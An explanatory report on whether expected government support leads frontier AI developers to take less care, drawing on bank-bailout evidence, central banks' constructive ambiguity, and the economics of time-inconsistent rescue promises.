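# Constructive ambiguity and conditional state support as remedies for moral hazard in AI developers

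## Why might expected state support make an AI developer less careful?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. In the standard example, from insurance, a cyclist whose policy pays in full for a stolen bicycle has less reason to buy a heavy lock than one who would have to pay for a replacement. This does not require dishonesty, because the lock saves the insured cyclist less money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual ways insurers guard against moral hazard: they make customers pay the first part of any loss, charge riskier customers more, carry out inspections, and refuse cover or reject claims when customers ignore agreed precautions.

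Companies can come to rely on the state in much the same way, though the state usually charges no premium and sends no inspector. Governments have rescued banks and carmakers, and a company that counts on such help has less to fear from disaster. The worry now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on developers' choices about which safeguards to build, how carefully to train a model and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. Those choices take time and money. State support means anything of value that a government gives a firm, including cash, guarantees, computing power, contracts and legal protection. It can weaken a developer's reasons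 to spend that time and money.

### Limited assets, expected support and competition

A developer might also take too little care for reasons other than expected state support. In an invented example, a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. On average it prevents $2 billion of damage, so it is worth its cost. A developer that owns $300 billion and would have to pay for all the damage will buy it.

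Any one of three changes would lead the developer to skip the precaution. If it owns only $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it just $0.5 billion on average, which is less than the precaution costs. If it owns $300 billion but expects the state to cover $120 billion of the damage, its average saving is $0.8 billion, which is still too little. If it expects no state help but the precaution delays a product and shifts $1.5 billion of profit to a rival, the precaution costs it $2.5 billion and saves it $2 billion on average, even though the lost profit has only moved from one company to another.

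The $50 billion developer has what this report calls the limited-assets problem; lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

Trout sets a lower bar and asks whether developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought that many start-ups would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money if investors stayed confident. His figures date from 2025 and are already out of date. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a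 row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limited assets therefore matter less than they did for the leading companies facing a $20 billion liability, but they still matter for every developer if the harm is on the scale of a pandemic.

Competition is probably a stronger day-to-day influence than expected state support. Trout points out that competition rewards some kinds of safety work. A company whose chatbot stops inventing facts will win customers. Work to prevent rare catastrophes brings no such reward, and a start-up quickly spending its investors' money has more reason to fear falling behind than a lawsuit that may never come.

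Anthropic's history fits this account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This explanation deserves some suspicion, because a company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for a retreat. But Anthropic has at least admitted that competition changed a safety commitment, and hope of rescue need not have played any part.

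This limits what any policy on rescues can achieve. A government that credibly ruled out all help would change the calculation for the developer that expected $120 billion, but the poor developer and the racing developer would behave as before.

### What charity hazard requires

Trout uses an existing name, charity hazard, for the moral hazard that arises when people expect the government to step in after a disaster. The state is in practice society's insurer of last resort, he argues, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or a critical industry. It often fails to charge for this protection. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and his article makes a case for compulsory insurance. The diagnosis does not depend on that remedy.)

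According to Trout, charity hazard in the AI industry requires at least two conditions. The harm must be large enough to force an emergency response from the state, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes experts warn of, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or AI agents that disable critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is becoming more likely because American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated the industry as critical.

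Both conditions concern what the government would do, but moral hazard depends on what the developer expects it to do. A company that has never seriously imagined causing a catastrophe has not counted on the government to rescue it from one.

State support after a disaster need not be a bailout. Trout includes emergency services that contain the damage, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help an important industry recover. These forms weaken the incentive to take care by different amounts, depending on whether they spare the people who make the decisions a loss they would otherwise bear. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion faces $200 billion of damage. If the state pays $120 billion to the victims, the remaining $80 billion still exceeds everything the developer owns. Its owners lose the company either way, so the relief gives them no new reason to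 be careless. A cheap loan that keeps those owners in charge does give them one, because it returns to them the future profits that bankruptcy would have taken.

Trout tests his thesis on the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, which supports it only modestly. After what he calls a cursory look, he judges that state charity was quite limited. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they ultimately paid the government back, which makes the help more like a short loan than a gift.

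A disaster could also turn the state against the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, public and regulatory hostility damaged the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident of 2011. A developer that expects a backlash like these has more reason to be careful, and Trout says that bailout and backlash exclude each other to an extent. They can still occur together, as when governments rescued banks after 2008 and then imposed stricter rules on them. A backlash also falls on the whole industry, so the company that cuts a corner bears only part of the punishment.

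### Evidence from German banks

The best evidence on whether expecting a rescue changes behaviour comes from banking, but the effect is hard to measure. Every bank that receives a rescue was already in trouble, so rescued banks would look risky even if no banker had counted on help. To tell whether expecting a rescue made banks take more risk, a researcher needs something that makes a rescue more likely without itself making the bank riskier.

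*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studied German banks from 1995 to 2006. The working-paper version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), covers 3,517 banks. In an average year, about 8% were in distress, meaning they would not have survived without support. About three-quarters of the distressed banks received new capital, and the rest merged into healthier banks. Which banks got capital depended partly on where and when they ran into trouble. Rescues were less common during state elections. They were more common in states that had recently rescued a large share of their troubled banks, and under a grand coalition of the main parties than under a conservative government.

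Dam and Koetter first used the distressed banks to work out how these regional facts, together with a bank's size, loans and reserves, predicted a rescue. They then gave every bank, including the sound ones, a predicted chance of rescue and asked whether banks with a higher chance got into distress more often. If *P* is the chance of distress and *π* the chance of rescue once in distress, the owners lose the bank's future profits with probability *P*(1 − *π*). In the working paper, *π* ran from about 38% for a bank one standard deviation below the average to about 89% for a bank one standard deviation above it. With a 5% chance of distress, the first bank has a 3.1% chance of disappearing and the second a 0.5% chance, so taking risks endangers the second bank's future profits much less.

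The second bank took more risk. In the published version, a two-standard-deviation rise in rescue expectations raised the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%, an increase of more than two-fifths in an outcome that threatens a bank's existence.

The method depends on the assumption that regional politics affects risk only through the chance of rescue. This may not hold, because German politicians often sit on the supervisory boards of local banks and might press them to lend freely before an election. But the effect remained when Dam and Koetter excluded the savings banks, which local governments own. They also controlled for unemployment, growth and business failures in each state, which partly addresses the concern that states with many rescues had weaker economies.

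A second limitation, more important here, is that the rescuers were the insurance funds of the banks' own associations. The study therefore shows what bankers do when they expect a rescue from somebody, but provides little evidence about state support in particular. Another German case provides more direct evidence. In 2001, after a lawsuit, the savings banks lost their government guarantees. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) treat this change as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, and in an earlier version of the paper they attribute a fall in the savings banks' risk-taking to the loss of the guarantees.

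In the working paper, warnings from the regulator did not reduce moral hazard. Measures aimed at managers, such as rejecting an appointment or restricting a manager's responsibilities, lowered the probability of distress by about 0.6 percentage points where they interacted with rescue expectations. Fines also appeared to help, though less clearly, and the results varied with the measure of risk.

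### How an AI developer differs from a bank

Only the direction of the effect carries over to AI, not the 6.6% and 9.4% figures, and even the direction needs to be applied with care.

For the German banks, the disaster that the researchers measured was financial failure itself. An AI developer, however, can go bankrupt without hurting anyone but its investors and customers, and its model can cause a catastrophe while the company is rich. Expected rescue from bankruptcy encourages a developer to borrow and build too much, while expected protection from the costs of an accident encourages it to neglect safety. Public argument about AI bailouts is mostly about rescue from bankruptcy, which is only loosely linked to safety and might even improve it. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms that mainly fear commercial failure take less care in order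 to survive. In that model, a cushion against commercial failure would remove one reason for cutting corners. But the cushion could also fund a faster race, and the German data don't show which effect would be stronger.

The banks in the study were mostly small and local, and they could watch what happened to hundreds of others. There are only a handful of AI companies, so they must guess whether the state would support them.

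AI developers might reasonably guess that no rescue will come. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that governments rescue companies for their political weight, which usually means jobs or strategic value. The American carmakers had many workers in an electorally important state, while OpenAI has few workers, mostly in California. A carmaker's factories lose much of their value when it collapses, but other companies could use an AI developer's chips, data centres and engineers. AI is also unpopular, and the German finding that rescues became rarer around elections suggests that this makes a rescue less likely. Writing after OpenAI's finance chief floated a "federal backstop" in November 2025, Leicht nevertheless thinks that a developer benefits from merely seeming too big to fail, because the impression reassures lenders and makes it politically damaging to withdraw other support.

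Friedman sees a reason for rescue that has no close parallel in banking. A failing developer might be near a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous owner or a foreign rival.

The financial difference is also shrinking. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, warns that banks, insurers and pension funds now help to finance the AI build-out, often through structures that hide who would bear the losses. Schiff, a Democratic senator who wants Congress to rule out a bailout, suspects that investors expect a rescue like those of 2008. Evidence from that crisis gives some reason to doubt this. Hett and Schmidt found that the prices of financial firms' debt and shares tracked the firms' riskiness less closely after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and hardly at all after Lehman Brothers failed, but they found no comparable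 change for non-financial firms. It is unclear whether investors would now treat a heavily indebted AI developer like a financial firm or a non-financial one.

### Two remedies

Governments that cannot rule out a rescue have tried two ways of making the prospect less harmful. One is constructive ambiguity, in which the authorities deliberately leave it uncertain whether, when and on what terms they will help. In *Systemic Risk, Interbank Market Contagion, and the Lender of Last Resort Function*, Bowe, Kolokolova and Michalski describe the hope that banks will behave as if they had no protection, even though the central bank may stand ready to step in. The other remedy is to attach conditions, as an insurer does when it insists on a good lock. A government can set the terms before trouble starts, so that only careful firms qualify for help, or impose them afterwards in return for a rescue,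 for instance by taking a share of the company or replacing its managers. Ambiguity requires very little of a government in advance, but firms can still estimate the odds of a rescue, as the German banks evidently did. Conditions require more, because someone has to check whether the firm has met them and then refuse help if it has not.

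## How is constructive ambiguity meant to work, and does it?

Constructive ambiguity comes from central banking, where it replaced an older doctrine that recommended almost the opposite. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years, so even a sound bank can run out of cash if too many depositors want their money at once. A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends to such a bank when nobody else will. The loan can save a bank that is illiquid, meaning it is short of cash but owns more than it owes. If the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns, lending to it mostly lets the quickest creditors withdraw their money while the slower ones share whatever remains.

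### Bagehot's rule and Overend Gurney

The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic version of the older doctrine in *Lombard Street* (1873). He argued that in a panic the Bank of England should lend freely, at a high rate of interest, to anyone with good security. Later writers call this a "penalty rate", but Goodhart and Lastra (2023) point out in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* that Bagehot never used the word "penalty". He meant a rate above the normal one but below what frightened lenders charge in a panic.

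Bagehot also wanted the Bank to announce this policy in advance. If the Bank refused a single borrower with good security, he reasoned, the news would spread through the market at once and deepen the alarm. Merchants who knew they could borrow would have no need to rush. A former governor of the Bank, Thomson Hankey, objected that even an implied promise of support threatened "any sound theory of banking". Central bankers have argued about this moral hazard objection ever since.

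Bagehot had a recent panic in mind. On 10 May 1866 the Bank of England let Overend, Gurney & Co., one of the world's largest money-market dealers, fail. The next day became known as Black Friday. About 200 other financial firms also failed. The Bank began lending to the rest of the market almost immediately.

Tucker (2020), in *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*, notes that three bankers, one of them a former governor, examined Overend's books before the refusal. (LOLR stands for lender of last resort.) One of the three advised against any rescue because the firm was so rotten. Tucker, a former deputy governor, infers that the Bank wanted to know whether Overend was solvent. If the Bank had cared only about security for a loan, Overend's partners could have brought their securities to it, and nobody would have needed to open the books. The inference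 is convincing, but the inspection records that might confirm it seem not to have survived.

On this reading, the Bank followed a simple rule of lending widely in a panic, but not to plainly insolvent firms. The rule was simple enough to publish, and a dealer could have worked out in advance whether it would qualify for a loan.

### How central bankers came to prefer vagueness

*Lombard Street* was mainly about supporting a whole market. According to *The IMF and the Lender-of-Last-Resort Function*, such operations later became rare, while rescues of individual institutions, often close to insolvency, became much more common. Constructive ambiguity took hold in these circumstances. That makes sense, because a promise to rescue individual banks reassures a reckless bank far more than a promise to lend to the market against good security, which the bank may no longer have when trouble comes.

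Tucker's source for the phrase "constructive ambiguity" is testimony that Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave to a Senate committee in 1990. By the end of that decade, the phrase described ordinary practice. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, reports that central banks rescued banks but did not publicly announce when they would do so. He also notes that there was no ambiguity when the troubled bank was large enough.

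### What the chance of rescue does to a bank's decision

An invented example shows how ambiguity is supposed to work. A risky strategy earns a bank's owners 10 and ends in failure one time in ten. Failure costs them 200 if nobody rescues the bank and 40 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of rescue, their expected loss is

0.1 × [200(1 − *p*) + 40*p*] = 20 − 16*p*.

The strategy pays if this loss is less than 10, which happens when *p* exceeds 0.625.

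| Chance of rescue (*p*) | Expected loss | Gain after expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 12 | −2 |
| 0.625 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.8 | +1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | +6 |

A central bank that never rescued anyone would deter the owners from taking the risk, but it would also have to let unlucky banks fail. If it always rescued them, the risk would be well worth taking. The policy is attractive because at *p* = 0.5 the owners stay cautious and the central bank can still save half of the banks that get into trouble anyway.

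This result does not depend on secrecy, since the owners would make the same choice if the central bank published the figure of 0.5. Leaving them unsure of *p* does not help. If they think *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, they will use the average, 0.6, and expect to lose 10.4, as they would if they knew that *p* was 0.6. Vagueness makes them more careful only if it leads them to underestimate the chance of rescue, or if they dislike uncertainty for its own sake. Similarly, Freixas writes that central bankers' argument for silence is inconsistent with the standard assumption of rational expectations, under which banks do not keep misjudging what the central bank will do.

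Bankers can also estimate the chance of a rescue from past cases. Freixas cites a 1995 survey by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world. The authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. An owner who relied on those figures would put *p* at 0.70, and the risky strategy in the example would pay.

The threshold of 0.625 also belongs to one bank and one strategy. If the strategy earned 15 instead of 10, it would pay at any *p* above about 0.31. A central bank would therefore need to know a good deal about each bank to choose the right odds. (It could also make rescue itself more painful: if a rescue cost the owners more than 100, the original strategy would not pay even at *p* = 1.)

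### When should a central bank leave rescue to chance?

Freixas looks for conditions under which ambiguity would be the best policy, because he knows of no substantial theoretical support for it. He compares the costs and benefits of rescuing a failing bank. Letting the bank collapse harms others and destroys the value of its continuing business. But a rescue pays creditors who are not covered by deposit insurance, which amounts to a subsidy and encourages banks to rely on being rescued.

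Freixas finds two possible policies for a central bank that can bind itself in advance. If a bank's failure would do too much harm, the central bank should always rescue it. Otherwise, it should adopt what game theorists call a mixed strategy, rescuing some eligible banks and not others according to fixed odds. In the basic version, a bank is eligible only if it has little uninsured debt. But if uninsured creditors usefully monitor the bank, the condition may reverse, so that only banks with enough uninsured debt are eligible.

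If the central bank in Freixas's model can't commit to a policy in advance, it doesn't randomise its rescues. It rescues or liquidates a failed bank, whichever costs less. Banks foresee this and arrange their borrowing to get the most out of the expected rescue. His case for ambiguity therefore holds only if the central bank can commit.

*A Model of the Lender of Last Resort* (Huang and Goodhart, 1999) derives ambiguity differently. It models a central bank that worries about moral hazard and about contagion, in which one bank's failure brings down others. If contagion is its main concern, the central bank is too willing to rescue banks, and they take a lot of risk. If moral hazard is its main concern, it has little incentive to rescue them, and they take less risk. When it worries about both, its incentive to rescue is only slightly weaker than with contagion alone.

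In the simplest, single-period version of the model, Huang and Goodhart find that the central bank should rescue only banks above a certain size. Over several periods, the best policy changes with the likelihood and consequences of failure, and with the chance that a bank asking for help is insolvent. An outsider who cannot see these things will find the policy hard to predict, even though it is not random. This kind of ambiguity is easier to sustain than a policy of choosing at random, because the central bank always does what it thinks best at the time. It is also a much weaker deterrent, because the central bank will usually think a rescue is best when contagion threatens.

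*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, by Eijffinger and Nijskens, also models bailouts as a lottery. A bank chooses how much cash to hold and how much capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Nobody would believe a central bank that promised never to help, because keeping the promise would cost too much, while constant help would encourage recklessness. The central bank therefore commits to helping with a probability in between, and the bank holds more capital and cash than the rules require, unless either is too expensive. Nijskens (2012), in *Bank Risk, Bailouts and Ambiguity*, adds that help becomes more likely if the central bank worries more about failures or if the penalty for accepting help is larger.

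This is the most favourable result for constructive ambiguity, and it rules out only one kind of broken promise. Eijffinger and Nijskens recognise that a government could not keep a promise never to rescue banks. A promise to rescue them half the time also requires the government to let some fail when it would rather save them, but their model assumes the government can do this.

### Large banks can guess the answer

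Even a central bank that kept to its chosen odds of rescue would have trouble applying them to the largest banks. Santos and Suarez (2013), in *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies*, show why with a numerical example. A troubled bank is worth 80 if the authorities close it at once and 50 if they keep it going. Closing it has a one-in-five chance of setting off a crisis across the financial system, and the central bank must decide before it knows whether that would happen.

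If the crisis would do damage of 300, the expected damage from closing the bank is 60. Closure saves 30 on the bank itself, so each refusal to help costs society 30 on average. If the crisis would do damage of 170, the expected damage is 34 and a refusal costs only 4. Suppose the central bank refuses help one time in five to make bankers more careful. Each time a bank needs help, this policy costs an average of 6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, for about the same improvement in the bankers' behaviour. Santos and Suarez find ambiguity worthwhile only in the second case.

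Ambiguity helps in a fairly narrow range of cases, and is most useful for failures that a government could almost tolerate. It has least to offer where the harm would be greatest, because a bank can be sure of support if everyone knows that its failure would cause a systemic crisis. For banks unlikely to cause one, Santos and Suarez find that ambiguity does more harm than good as long as regulators have set the right rules on how much cash banks hold.

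Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, offer a more hopeful account, in which the government itself is uncertain. When the first bank gets into trouble, officials often do not know whether the problem is isolated or the start of a general crisis. If it is isolated, a healthy rival can take over the failing bank without public money. The government therefore has a good reason to wait, and the first bank may fail in the meantime. No bank wants to be first, so each tries to borrow a little less than its rivals. In the simplest version of the model, this competition eliminates all the excessive borrowing. A considerable advantage over a lottery is that the government does not have to promise anything.

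The mechanism works best when there are many banks of similar size. A single very large bank may be too big for its rivals to take over, so the government has to rescue it even if it is the first to fail. That bank can borrow as much as it likes. The smaller banks then take more risk too, because they only need to be slightly safer than the large one.

This mechanism would be weak because there are so few frontier AI developers. It might still work for a bankruptcy if Leicht is right that rivals could reuse what a failed developer leaves behind, because the government could then wait for a buyer. After an accident, the government could not wait in the same way, because a new owner would not help the people the company's model had already harmed.

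### Doubt can feed a panic

Bankers are supposed to respond to ambiguity in quiet years, when they decide how much risk to take, but depositors and other creditors respond to it in a crisis. A creditor who is unsure whether the central bank will help has a reason to withdraw money before others do. Bagehot hoped to prevent this rush with a public promise of help.

Nosal and Ordoñez cite work by Alex Cukierman and Yehuda Izhakian showing that uncertainty about what policymakers will do can cause sudden financial collapses. That result applies to investors who judge each choice by its worst possible outcome. For them, a 50% chance of rescue is no better than none. The bank's owners may still treat it as 50%. If so, ambiguity gives creditors the strongest reason to run but gives owners only a moderate reason to be careful.

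Central banks tend to drop the ambiguity in a panic. Nijskens describes how they provided practically unlimited support after the 2008 crisis began, even to banks that were not important enough to need saving. Goodhart and Lastra note that after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to provide emergency funds to all deposit-taking institutions that needed them. The authorities also protected all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit. These announcements may well have been the right way to stop a panic, but they also gave every banker reason to expect similar support next time. Nijskens still thinks a return to ambiguity, backed by a credible central bank, might be more sustainable than a standing guarantee.

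### Discretion and favouritism

A central bank that never explains when it will help can favour its friends. Some historians suspect the Bank of England did so in 1866, using the crisis to make an example of Overend Gurney, which had grown aggressive and challenged the Bank's authority in the money market. Barings was far better connected, and its family had accumulated five peerages. When it got into trouble over Latin American railways in 1890, the Bank had its books inspected, received a report that it was solvent and organised a guarantee from the London banks. Tucker thinks the Bank applied the same solvency test in both cases. He also mentions recent archival research that casts doubt on the report about Barings, although there is no evidence that the governor knew of any error.

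An honest test and simple favouritism would have led to the same two decisions. If the test is published, outsiders can at least check the decisions against it. The political pattern that Dam and Koetter found in German rescues is another reason for concern.

Tucker would replace much of the ambiguity with a firm public rule that central banks must not lend to a bank they know to be fundamentally insolvent. Such a loan moves losses from creditors who can withdraw their money quickly to those who cannot, and he thinks only elected politicians should make that choice. The European Central Bank has gone some way towards such a rule. Under a 2017 agreement, a bank counts as solvent if it meets the minimum capital requirements or has a credible prospect of meeting them again within 24 weeks.

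Goodhart and Lastra doubt that anyone can apply a solvency test reliably in a crisis. A bank usually runs out of cash because other lenders already suspect that it is insolvent, and whether it is may depend on what markets do next. They write that nobody will ever know whether Lehman Brothers could have recovered if the Federal Reserve had lent to it in 2008. Tucker accepts that some cases are very hard but insists that others are easy, and that a competent team can value a bank's assets one group at a time. His argument is stronger for a firm as deeply insolvent as Overend. In borderline cases, though, officials will still have to use their judgment, so some of the ambiguity will return.

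### Goodfriend and Lacker's case for reputation

Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, criticize constructive ambiguity most directly. They compare a central bank with a commercial bank that offers a company a line of credit. The commercial bank has its own money at stake, and its contract lets it stop lending if the borrower's finances deteriorate. A central bank takes collateral for its loans and seldom loses money, so the losses fall on the deposit insurance fund or on taxpayers. But if it refuses to lend and a crisis follows, it will get the blame. It therefore tends to lend whenever refusing looks even slightly dangerous.

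Announcing an ambiguous policy changes none of these incentives. Goodfriend and Lacker argue that to make its help truly uncertain, a central bank would have to decide each case at random and obey the result. It would sometimes have to refuse a bank it thought it should save, and sometimes lend to one that did not need saving. In any real crisis it would want to override the result. Markets would learn from its actual decisions to disregard the announced policy.

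Tax authorities do use chance successfully, inspecting some returns at random to discourage cheating on the rest. Goodfriend and Lacker point to two differences from bank rescues. Tax authorities have learned that evasion rises if they stop inspecting, and they inspect so many returns that one more or less hardly affects anyone's estimate of the odds. Bank rescues are rare, so each one can change bankers' estimates noticeably. Suppose that bankers in the earlier example have seen five rescues in ten failures and put *p* at 0.5. After four more failures, all ending in rescue, they have seen nine in fourteen and put it at 0.64, which is enough to make the risky strategy worthwhile. More banks will then get into trouble and the central bank will face more occasions to rescue them, so ambiguity can increase risk over time.

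Goodfriend and Lacker also reject several other remedies, such as extending supervision to more firms, which may suggest that the government has accepted responsibility for those firms. This objection applies directly to AI, because a government that inspects and certifies developers might appear to back them.

Goodfriend and Lacker accept only one solution, a reputation for restraint, and they model it on the defeat of inflation. In the 1960s and 1970s the Federal Reserve let prices rise in the hope of keeping unemployment low. Workers and firms came to expect inflation and raised wages and prices in advance, which cancelled out much of the benefit. Several attempts to stop inflation failed when unemployment rose. People came to believe that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low only after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and it held firm through a serious recession. Goodfriend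 and Lacker expect central bank lending to follow a similar course. Generous rescues will lead to more frequent crises until the public is willing to accept the pain of a refusal, and repeated refusals will eventually make banks more careful.

They wrote in 1999 that this process seemed to be at an early stage, and that no financial crisis had yet followed a refusal by the Federal Reserve. Such a crisis came in 2008, when the authorities let Lehman Brothers fail. Markets collapsed, and the government responded with huge support. Investors seem to have learned from this that the government would not refuse again, which fits the drop in their attention to risk that Hett and Schmidt found.

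The comparison with inflation also has weaknesses. A central bank can show its resolve on inflation every month, but it may wait a decade for a chance to refuse to rescue a large bank. And a recession, however painful, is easier to control than a banking collapse. Goodfriend and Lacker explain persuasively why ambiguity fails, but they are less convincing that a government could ever tolerate the harm involved in building the reputation they recommend. Building that reputation would be even harder with AI, because there may be very few disasters from which a developer could learn how the government behaves.

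### Has the worry about moral hazard gone too far?

Economists also disagree about how much harm moral hazard does. In September 2007, Bank of England governor Mervyn King warned that generous emergency lending would penalise banks that had avoided risky investments and make future crises worse. Very soon afterwards, the Bank had to support the mortgage lender Northern Rock. Former US treasury secretary Larry Summers responded to this kind of argument by saying that "moral hazard fundamentalism" was at least as dangerous as moral hazard.

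*A Quantitative Model of International Lending of Last Resort* (Gete and Melkadze, 2019) gives Summers's side some support. In its model, a lender of last resort leads banks to borrow more, which makes the system more fragile, but it also makes crises milder. With realistic figures, the second effect is larger, and the economy is better off with the lender. This depends on emergency loans being effective once a crisis has begun, as when cash stops a bank run. The balance might well be different for an AI accident, because money cannot recall a dangerous model that criminals have already copied.

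Goodhart and Lastra think that attempts to prevent moral hazard can stop emergency lending from working at all. Their main concern is stigma. If people learn that a bank has asked the central bank for emergency loans, they will assume it is desperate, as happened with Northern Rock. Banks therefore put off asking until it is probably too late. A developer that discovered a serious flaw in a deployed model might also delay if asking the government for help meant immediate publicity and punishment.

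Instead, they propose a grace period. For about a month, a bank could borrow against good security at only slightly more than the normal market rate, and the central bank would keep the loan secret. After that the rate would rise, perhaps by one percentage point, and after another month or so the loan might become public. They are open to other time limits. Banks would know that they could borrow, so secrecy would serve only to hide the borrowers' names.

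This may seem too lenient, but Goodhart and Lastra would penalise the people who made the bad decisions. They blame moral hazard in banks mainly on the limited liability of executives and directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares and so gain when the share price rises but lose much less if the bank fails. They would make these people personally liable for a multiple of their stake, or even without limit. A banker facing that liability would have reason to be careful even if everyone knew the central bank would save the bank.

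## Why do governments break promises not to rescue?

A government can sincerely promise never to rescue a firm and still have good reason to change its mind when the firm fails. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. The rescue lotteries that Freixas and Nijskens studied avoid this problem only because the central banks in their models can commit to a policy in advance.

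*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses houses on a flood plain to explain the problem. The government would prefer that nobody build there. If people believed that it would never pay for dams and levees, they would live somewhere else. But once the houses are built, protecting them is worth the money. People know this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

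In a simplified version of the mathematics, *x* is what people decide today, *g* is what the government does later, and *S*(*x*, *g*) is the benefit to society. People choose *x* after working out what *g* will be. The best policy to announce satisfies

∂*S*/∂*g* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*g*) = 0.

The second term is the effect of the expected policy on today's decisions. By the time the government acts, *x* can no longer change, so the government drops that term and sets ∂*S*/∂*g* = 0. The two conditions give the same policy only if people ignore what the government will do later, or if their decisions make no difference to society.

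Politicians need not be weak or foolish to break these promises. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the government's aims, and that officials know exactly what their actions will do and take the future into account. But nothing makes future officials consider how people's expectations of what they will do affect decisions made today.

Kydland and Prescott need to assume only that people have some idea of how officials respond to events, not that people can forecast policy perfectly.

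### Working backwards from a failure

Suppose that a large firm is failing and its collapse would cost the public 500. A rescue would cost 100 now and at most another 150 later, because it would encourage other firms to take risks and damage the government's reputation. The government rescues the firm because it would lose at most 250 instead of 500. Its earlier promise not to rescue affects the decision only through the later cost, which would have to exceed 400 before refusing became the better choice.

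A few years earlier, the firm is deciding how much risk to take. Its chance of failing is 2% if it is careful and 6% if it takes more risk. The extra risk is profitable for its owners only if they expect a rescue. They can do the sum above as easily as the government can, so they expect a rescue and take the risk.

| Firm's conduct | Government's response to failure | Average cost to the public |
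|---|---|---|
| Careful | Refuses help | 2% × 500 = 10 |
| Risky | Rescues | 6% × 250 = 15 |
| Careful | Rescues | 2% × 250 = 5 |

A promise of no rescue would reduce the average cost from 15 to 10 if the firm believed it. The lowest average cost, 5, occurs when the firm is careful and the government still rescues it if it is unlucky. A rule about the firm's conduct might produce that outcome, which no promise about rescues can do. In the flood plain example, the equivalent rule is a law against building houses there, and Kydland and Prescott note that people build only because no such law exists.

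A government could also reduce the damage a collapse would do. If it brought that damage down from 500 to below the cost of a rescue, it could refuse help without having to keep an unpleasant promise. Firms have the opposite incentive, because a firm can be more certain of a rescue if its collapse would do more damage. One way to increase the damage is to fail at the same time as the other firms.

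### Why firms gain by failing together

In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that if only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but if many fail at once, the regulator finds it best to bail out some or all of them. Banks therefore have a reason to take the same risks as one another.

An invented example with two banks shows how this works. Each has a 10% chance of failing. A bailout is worth 60 to a bank's owners, and buying a failed rival cheaply is worth 40. If the banks lend to unrelated industries, there is a 1% chance that both fail and get bailed out, and a 9% chance that a given bank survives to buy the other. Its owners' expected gain is

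0.01 × 60 + 0.09 × 40 = 4.2.

If both banks make identical loans, they always fail together, and the expected gain is 0.10 × 60 = 6. So they make identical loans. Neither bank is more likely to fail, but the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 10%. With these odds, the banks copy each other whenever a bailout is worth more than the chance to buy a rival.

Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd, so breaking up large banks would not remove the problem. Their result also weakens the hopeful account from Nosal and Ordoñez, in which every bank tries not to be the first to fail, because a bank can avoid failing first by taking the same risks as other banks, so that they fail together. A partial remedy, from later work by Acharya and Yorulmazer, is to subsidise healthy banks that take over failed ones. This helps in a crisis about as much as a bailout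 does, but it rewards banks for having taken different risks from those that failed.

In those models, banks choose how similar their risks are but not how much risk to take. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) lets them choose both. A bank can grow faster by borrowing short-term, but a shock may then leave it unable to borrow again. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, a crude tool because it affects the whole economy. Some of the harms, such as cheap loans for worthless projects and a loss of credibility, are much the same however many banks need help.

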